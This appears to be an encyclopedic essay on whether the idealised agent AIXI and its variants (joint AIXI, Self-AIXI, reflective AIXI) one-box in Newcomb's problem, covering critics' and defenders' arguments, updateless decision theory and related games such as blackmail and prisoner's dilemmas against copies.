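The two evidential theories agree in all three games but differ in a longer version of the parasite problem, in which a doctor can cure the agent for a fee of 4. An action-evidential agent values staying away from the doctor at about −4.3, so it pays the fee. A policy-evidential agent already knows that it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one, and it counts that as evidence of good health. It therefore values staying away at about −3.5 and doesn't pay.

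All these agents start with a complete model of their situation, including how likely they are to take each action, whereas AIXI would have to learn such a model.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to give AIXI a self-model is to let its programs output its actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result "joint AIXI". Its hypotheses take no input and generate the whole history, actions included. Let wᵢ be the starting weight of hypothesis i, and let νᵢ(h, a) be the probability it gives to the history h followed by action a. When joint AIXI considers action a, it uses the weight

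$$w_i(h,a)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h,a)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(h,a)}.$$

Joint AIXI therefore gives a hypothesis more weight if it made the considered action likely, whereas AIXI's own equation gives it the same weight whichever action is considered. Suppose joint AIXI has two equally weighted hypotheses left. In one, the box is full and AIXI one-boxes with probability 0.99, and in the other, the box is empty and AIXI two-boxes with probability 0.99. When joint AIXI considers one-boxing, the full-box hypothesis gets 99% of the weight, and the expected payoffs again match EDT's. Wyeth and Hutter class the agent as action-evidential because it treats the action it is considering as evidence, but not its later plans.

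This makes sense of an argument that AIXI itself would one-box. The argument sorts programs by the action and outcome they produce next.

| Class | Action | Opaque box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One box | Full | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | Both | Empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | One box | Empty | $0 |
| 4 | Both | Full | $1,001,000 |
| 5 | Anything else | | |

An experienced agent can neglect class 5, which covers outcomes that make no physical sense. If c₁ to c₄ are the total weights of the other classes, the argument gives the two actions the values

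$$V(\text{one box})=\frac{1{,}000{,}000\,c_1}{c_1+c_3},\qquad V(\text{both})=\frac{1{,}000\,c_2+1{,}001{,}000\,c_4}{c_2+c_4}.$$

The predictor is wrong in classes 3 and 4. An agent convinced that the predictor is accurate must give these classes little weight compared with classes 1 and 2, so one-boxing has the higher expected value. If cases where the predictor is wrong make up 1% of the weight for each action, the expected values are the same as EDT's.

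The arithmetic is right, but it describes joint AIXI rather than AIXI. The denominator c₁ + c₃ is the probability that the agent will take one box, and AIXI has no such probability. A full-box program falls into class 1 when AIXI considers taking one box and into class 4 when it considers taking both, and AIXI can't keep the program in the first case and discard it in the second. The two agents are easy to confuse because the programs in Solomonoff's original theory, like those in joint AIXI, have no input.

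The common-cause program was the main reason for AIXI to two-box, because it fills the box without reading the action. In joint AIXI it favors one-boxing, because it also outputs the action, and a full box goes together with one-boxing. Joint AIXI therefore needs no exotic program to connect the box's contents to the action.

Joint AIXI has problems of its own. Wyeth and Hutter consider a very simple environment, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will copy its action. Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because one short environment program copies any action it takes. Joint AIXI's hypotheses have to account for the actions too, and an adversary can choose actions that exploit this.

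The missing probability goes to hypotheses that produce no next percept, much like the looping programs in the single game, rather than to the wrong digit. Wyeth and Hutter show that rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols to add up to 1 repairs the failure for every deterministic environment. It is not known whether anything similar works for environments that involve chance. It is also unclear how much the failure matters in practice, since joint AIXI picks its own actions and might never produce the sequence an adversary would choose.

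### Agents that can predict agents like themselves

An agent can predict its own actions and still two-box. Self-AIXI, another variant that Wyeth and Hutter discuss, is uncertain about both its own policy and its environment, and at each step it picks the action that looks best given how it expects to behave afterwards. But its prior treats policy and environment as independent, weighting each pair by the product of their separate weights, so learning what it will do doesn't change its beliefs about what is in the box. With a universal prior of this kind, its predictions of percepts reduce to ordinary AIXI's, and the same argument for taking both boxes applies.

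Reflective AIXI removes a different limitation of ordinary AIXI, whose hypotheses can't include a predictor that runs AIXI's own calculation. Reflective AIXI's hypotheses can consult a "reflective oracle", an idealized device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The oracle can be limit-computable, which makes reflective AIXI easier to approximate than AIXI is known to be. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a class of policies that includes every computable policy and the relevant ideal Bayesian agents, so these agents can have accurate hypotheses about each other. Reflective AIXI could therefore have an exact model of Omega simulating it. But its environments still take its action as an input, so it would still favour two-boxing under a hypothesis in which Omega fills the box by simulation.

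Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, combine the two ideas without assuming that agent and environment are independent. Their embedded agents have beliefs about whole "universes" that include themselves, and use a universal predictor that can reason consistently about other agents using the same predictor. The researchers prove that under a simplicity prior, agent and environment always carry some information about each other, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. Such an agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. It cooperates because it expects the copy to make the same choice, just as a one-boxer expects the forecast to match her choice.

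The strength of the connection still matters in Newcomb's problem. An evidential agent one-boxes only if the probability of a full box is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, and a proof that some connection exists doesn't guarantee one of that size. Meulemans and colleagues show that their agents eventually respond almost optimally to their own beliefs, including beliefs about how their choices correlate with those of others. The agents' behaviour reflects how similar they really are only under further conditions.

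## The argument that ideal agents need another decision theory, and the replies

Joint AIXI favours one-boxing only because its designers changed AIXI's definition. Critics of the original think it needed changing anyway. Their argument has four steps:

1. AIXI is the best available ideal of a reinforcement learner.
2. AIXI cannot represent its own choice and a prediction of that choice as the output of a single computation.
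3. In Newcomb's problem and similar games, it therefore loses money that another algorithm would win.
4. AIXI already has unlimited computing power, so more of it would not help. The ideal itself is wrong.

Hutter's claims for AIXI are a reason to scrutinize it in this way. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic and a defender of the agent, quotes him calling it "the most intelligent environment-independent system possible".

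Among the critics' best-known texts, the dialogue, which builds on arguments by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, never mentions Newcomb's problem. Its main example is an AIXI that drops an anvil on its own computer because none of its hypotheses imply that the blow would end its thinking. *Embedded Agency* likewise objects to the separation between agent and world. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) discusses Newcomb-like problems, but it criticizes CDT and doesn't discuss AIXI. The argument above combines these two criticisms, and it works only if AIXI reasons like a CDT agent.

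### AIXI against its own copy

An early form of the objection used the prisoner's dilemma instead of Newcomb's problem. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, two identical agents each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

A CDT agent playing against its copy holds the copy's move fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent defects. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated.

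Critics expect AIXI to do the same. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that if two identical AIXIs met, neither could draw direct conclusions about itself from the other's computations, because AIXI isn't in its own hypothesis space. But AIXI does have a short program in which the other player simply makes whatever move AIXI makes. Let m be the weight of such mirror programs, and q the weight of programs in which the other player cooperates regardless. In the remaining programs, it defects regardless. Then

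$$V(\text{cooperate})=2m+2q,\qquad V(\text{defect})=1+2q.$$

AIXI cooperates if m is above one half, a much higher threshold than the 0.001 in Newcomb's problem. The critics are probably right about a single game.

Many rounds against a copy could change this. Unlike Omega, a second AIXI is uncomputable. If its moves follow no simple pattern, a program that doesn't read the first AIXI's actions has to list those moves, and the list soon becomes longer than the mirror program. But if both agents defect from the start, "the other player always defects" is also a short program, and the agents might then never find out what cooperation would have earned.

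### Whether AIXI is a CDT agent

CDT needs the probability that each outcome would occur if the agent took a given action, and causal decision theorists disagree about how to calculate it. For AIXI the method is definite, because its environment programs supply these probabilities. Hutter took the planning part of AIXI from sequential decision theory, which dates from the 1950s and is older than CDT, but CDT is general enough to include that theory.

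This definition of CDT is so general that the label explains little. Even EDT becomes a special case of CDT if one uses ordinary conditional probabilities as the causal ones. The important question is what an agent counts as an effect of its action. The textbook CDT agent knows that it can't influence the opaque box, whereas AIXI has to learn this from its programs. An objection to CDT therefore applies to AIXI only where AIXI's programs imply the same causal relations as the textbook account.

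### Decision theories that would win

Soares and Fallenstein attribute CDT's losses to two features. The first is that a CDT agent waits for its observations and then picks the best action given them. They illustrate the problem with a blackmailer who can release a computer virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He predicts the agent perfectly and releases the virus only if he expects it to pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a CDT agent pays. The blackmailer foresees this and releases the virus, which he would not have done if the agent always refused to pay.

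The second feature is that an agent using CDT evaluates each choice by changing only its own action and holding fixed everything that action doesn't cause, including the output of an identical program running elsewhere. The agent therefore considers outcomes that cannot happen, such as one copy cooperating while the other defects.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, drops both features. A UDT agent chooses the policy that looks best before it takes its observations into account, and it evaluates each policy as if every instance of its algorithm would follow it. Under functional decision theory, which is closely related, the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the mathematical function its decision procedure computes, wherever anything computes that function. Under either theory, an agent cooperates with its copy for purely selfish reasons, and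 it takes one box if Omega's forecast comes from running the same algorithm.

EDT also recommends one-boxing, but Soares and Fallenstein think it can be exploited. In their example, an agent believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. She sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent wouldn't. The message explains all this and asks for the $100 million.

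An EDT agent treats paying as evidence that there is no scandal, so it would rather pay $100 million than lose $150 million. It therefore gets the message and pays in 99.6% of cases. Including losses from the scandal, it loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for an agent that never pays. Repairing AIXI by letting it treat its actions as evidence, as joint AIXI does, risks similar losses.

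### Whether two-boxing is a mistake

Causal decision theorists deny that the two-boxer loses money it could have won. Whatever the opaque box holds, the two-boxer takes all the money there is, and the one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind. One-boxers end up richer because the predictor had put more money in their boxes. On this view, the predictor rewards irrationality. Two-boxing remains the more popular answer among philosophers, favoured by about 39% in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, compared with 31% for one-boxing.

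Soares and Fallenstein consider what a programmer should do. If she can alter one of two copies after the copying, she should make it defect, as CDT recommends. If she is writing the algorithm that both copies will run, she should make it cooperate. CDT itself recommends this before the copying, because an agent can then expect a payoff of 1 if it keeps using CDT and 2 if it rewrites itself to cooperate.

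A two-boxer can accept all this. It may be rational for an agent to make itself act irrationally later, just as it may be rational for a person to take a pill that causes a harmless delusion if someone pays them enough. Choosing an action, choosing a policy and designing an agent are different problems, and the best answer to one may not be the best answer to another. AIXI is defined as a way of choosing actions, so to show that it is the wrong ideal, critics must also show that an ideal agent should solve the design problem.

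Some defenders of AIXI also accuse the critics of cherry-picking games. Any feature that helps an agent in one game may hurt it in another, and anyone can invent a game that punishes a particular algorithm. Newcomb's problem is fairer, because the predictor responds only to what the agent chooses, not to how it chooses. But UDT also does badly in some games. In one that Soares and Fallenstein describe, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The human knows that the agent can simulate her, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so it gets the smaller payout even though it is the better predictor.

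### Agents whose code others can read

Other examples concern AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. In one thought experiment, AIXItl runs on a robot holding cargo worth $1. Omega holds cargo worth $100 and is willing to trade, but can't simulate such a large program. It therefore inspects the first eight registers of the robot's memory and trades only if they contain a simple program that is certain to hand over the cargo.

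A tiny program written for this game wins the $100, but AIXItl never does, however long it trains. AIXItl controls what goes into the robot's output register, while Omega looks for particular code in the other registers, and AIXItl's equation includes no action for rewriting those.

If AIXItl's output could overwrite the robot's code, AIXItl would probably replace itself with something useless before it had learned how the game works. A safer design runs AIXItl on a virtual machine. AIXItl outputs a program, the robot runs it for a while, and a backup then restores AIXItl. This might satisfy Omega, and for AIXItl, writing a program is just another action. The tiny program also has an unfair advantage because its author knew the rules.

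Defenders of AIXI conclude more broadly from such cases that if the environment reacts to how an agent is written, or to the heat its processor gives off, the best design depends on the details of that environment. They see finding that design as an engineering problem that no general decision theory can solve. Humans wouldn't do well in these games either. Suppose a doctor would treat a patient only if a brain scan showed a specified pattern. The patient could steer her thoughts a little, but she couldn't set individual neurons.

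This is a good answer to the register game, but it doesn't resolve Newcomb's problem, in which Omega would treat two differently written programs the same if they made the same choice.

Defenders also say that agents rarely meet others who have read their code. Soares and Fallenstein reply that the other party needn't read it perfectly. They imagine an AI system playing a prisoner's dilemma against its own programmers, who can predict its move with 90% accuracy. If the programmers match the move they predict, an AI that cooperates gets 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, while one that defects gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Programmers usually have their AI system's code, so the situation isn't far-fetched, although it is less clear how often they would play such a game with it.

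### Hiding the code or building a successor

A causal agent that sees the danger could keep its code secret, or build a successor that uses a better decision theory. If either works, designers don't need to settle decision theory before they build a powerful AI.

Hiding its code helps an agent against blackmailers, who need to know that their victim will pay. But in Newcomb's problem the agent profits from being predictable, and Omega has no reason to fill the opaque box if the agent hides its code.

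AIXI can win the $1,000,000 by building a successor if Omega hasn't made its prediction yet. Suppose that tomorrow Omega will examine whichever machine is going to play. If AIXI builds a one-boxing machine to play in its place, and the winnings count as AIXI's reward, it expects $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. The machine is an ordinary object in AIXI's environment, and building it causes Omega to fill the box. The causal agent in the earlier contract example signed for the same reason.

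Now suppose Omega made its forecast before AIXI was switched on, by studying AIXI's definition. Under every full-box or empty-box program, a one-boxing successor gets $1,000 less than a two-boxing one. AIXI therefore has no reason to build a one-boxing successor unless action-dependent programs already have enough weight, in which case AIXI would one-box itself.

Soares and Fallenstein make the same point with what they call "retro blackmail". The blackmailer with the virus now has the agent's original source code, and the agent can rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. If he works out from the original code that the agent would rewrite itself to refuse blackmail, he doesn't release the virus.

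A CDT agent declines this opportunity because it reasons that the blackmailer's forecast depends on its original code, and nothing it does now can change that. If he is going to release the virus anyway, the agent is better off being able to pay $100 million to avoid a $150 million loss. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain of being blackmailed would pay $49 million to stop somebody from removing that ability.

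They conclude that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to handle only predictions that the rewrite can still influence. It would keep losing to anyone whose prediction was based on an earlier version of the agent. The successor reply therefore covers many practical cases, but not the one in which Omega has already studied the agent.

### An agent that might be a simulation

The easiest way to predict a complicated program is often to run it. If Omega does this, the simulated agent and the real one see the same boxes, and neither can tell whether it is the simulation. Some defenders of CDT think this uncertainty is enough to make a causal agent take one box.

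Suppose the agent gives probability s to being the simulation. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes Omega to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If it is the real agent, one-boxing costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better if

$$1{,}000{,}000\,s>1{,}000\,(1-s),$$

which means that s only has to exceed 1/1,001. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be either, one-boxing leads by $499,500.

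This calculation assumes that the simulated agent's goal includes the real agent's winnings. AIXI maximises only the reward in its own percepts. If Omega switches off the simulation after the choice, the simulated AIXI gets no further reward whatever it does. Only the possibility of being real then affects the comparison, and it still favours taking both boxes. If Omega keeps the simulation running and pays the simulated agent from simulated boxes with fixed contents, taking both is again worth $1,000 more.

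The simulated AIXI would have a reason to take one box if its own reward depended on how much the real agent won. But a program that worked this way would be another action-dependent program, and it would have to be short enough to affect AIXI's choice. The mere possibility that AIXI is a simulation doesn't make that program short.

The reply could work for an agent with a different goal. Some researchers have proposed variants of AIXI that value states of the world instead of a reward signal, and such an agent might care about money that its simulation earns for it. This would answer the critics, because it changes the agent's goal and not its decision theory, but it would not defend AIXI as Hutter defined it. The reply also fails if the predictor reasons about the agent without running it, as a predictor of AIXI would have to, since nobody can run AIXI.

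### Whether there is a better ideal

The defender in *The Problem with AIXI* says that a flaw nobody can avoid isn't much of a flaw. The critic answers that there is probably some way to do better, since humans don't drop anvils on their own heads. Human behaviour gives less reason to expect a better way of handling Newcomb's problem, because people who have studied it for decades still disagree.

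UDT would be the obvious replacement, but it has no complete definition comparable to AIXI's equation. Soares and Fallenstein examine a version based on proofs. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a policy that provably leads to each, and adopts the first one it finds. If Omega runs the agent's own algorithm and never errs, the agent can prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. It finds no proof that any policy yields $1,001,000, so it takes one box. Like AIXI, this procedure is uncomputable, which is acceptable in a definition of an ideal agent.

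The proof-based method has worse problems. If Omega errs at random 1% of the time, there is no proof that one-boxing yields the million. The method can also go wrong when it evaluates other agents. Suppose an agent can choose High, Medium or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but its program always outputs Low. One can then prove that the agent doesn't choose Medium. Since anything follows from a contradiction, one can also prove "if the agent chooses Medium, it gets 3", and the method may pick Medium as the best choice.

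Soares and Fallenstein say that avoiding such results requires a theory of what would follow if an algorithm produced an output it provably doesn't produce, and that nobody has a satisfactory one. The theory would also have to cover predictors that model an agent only roughly. Any predictor of AIXI would model it only roughly, because AIXI is uncomputable.
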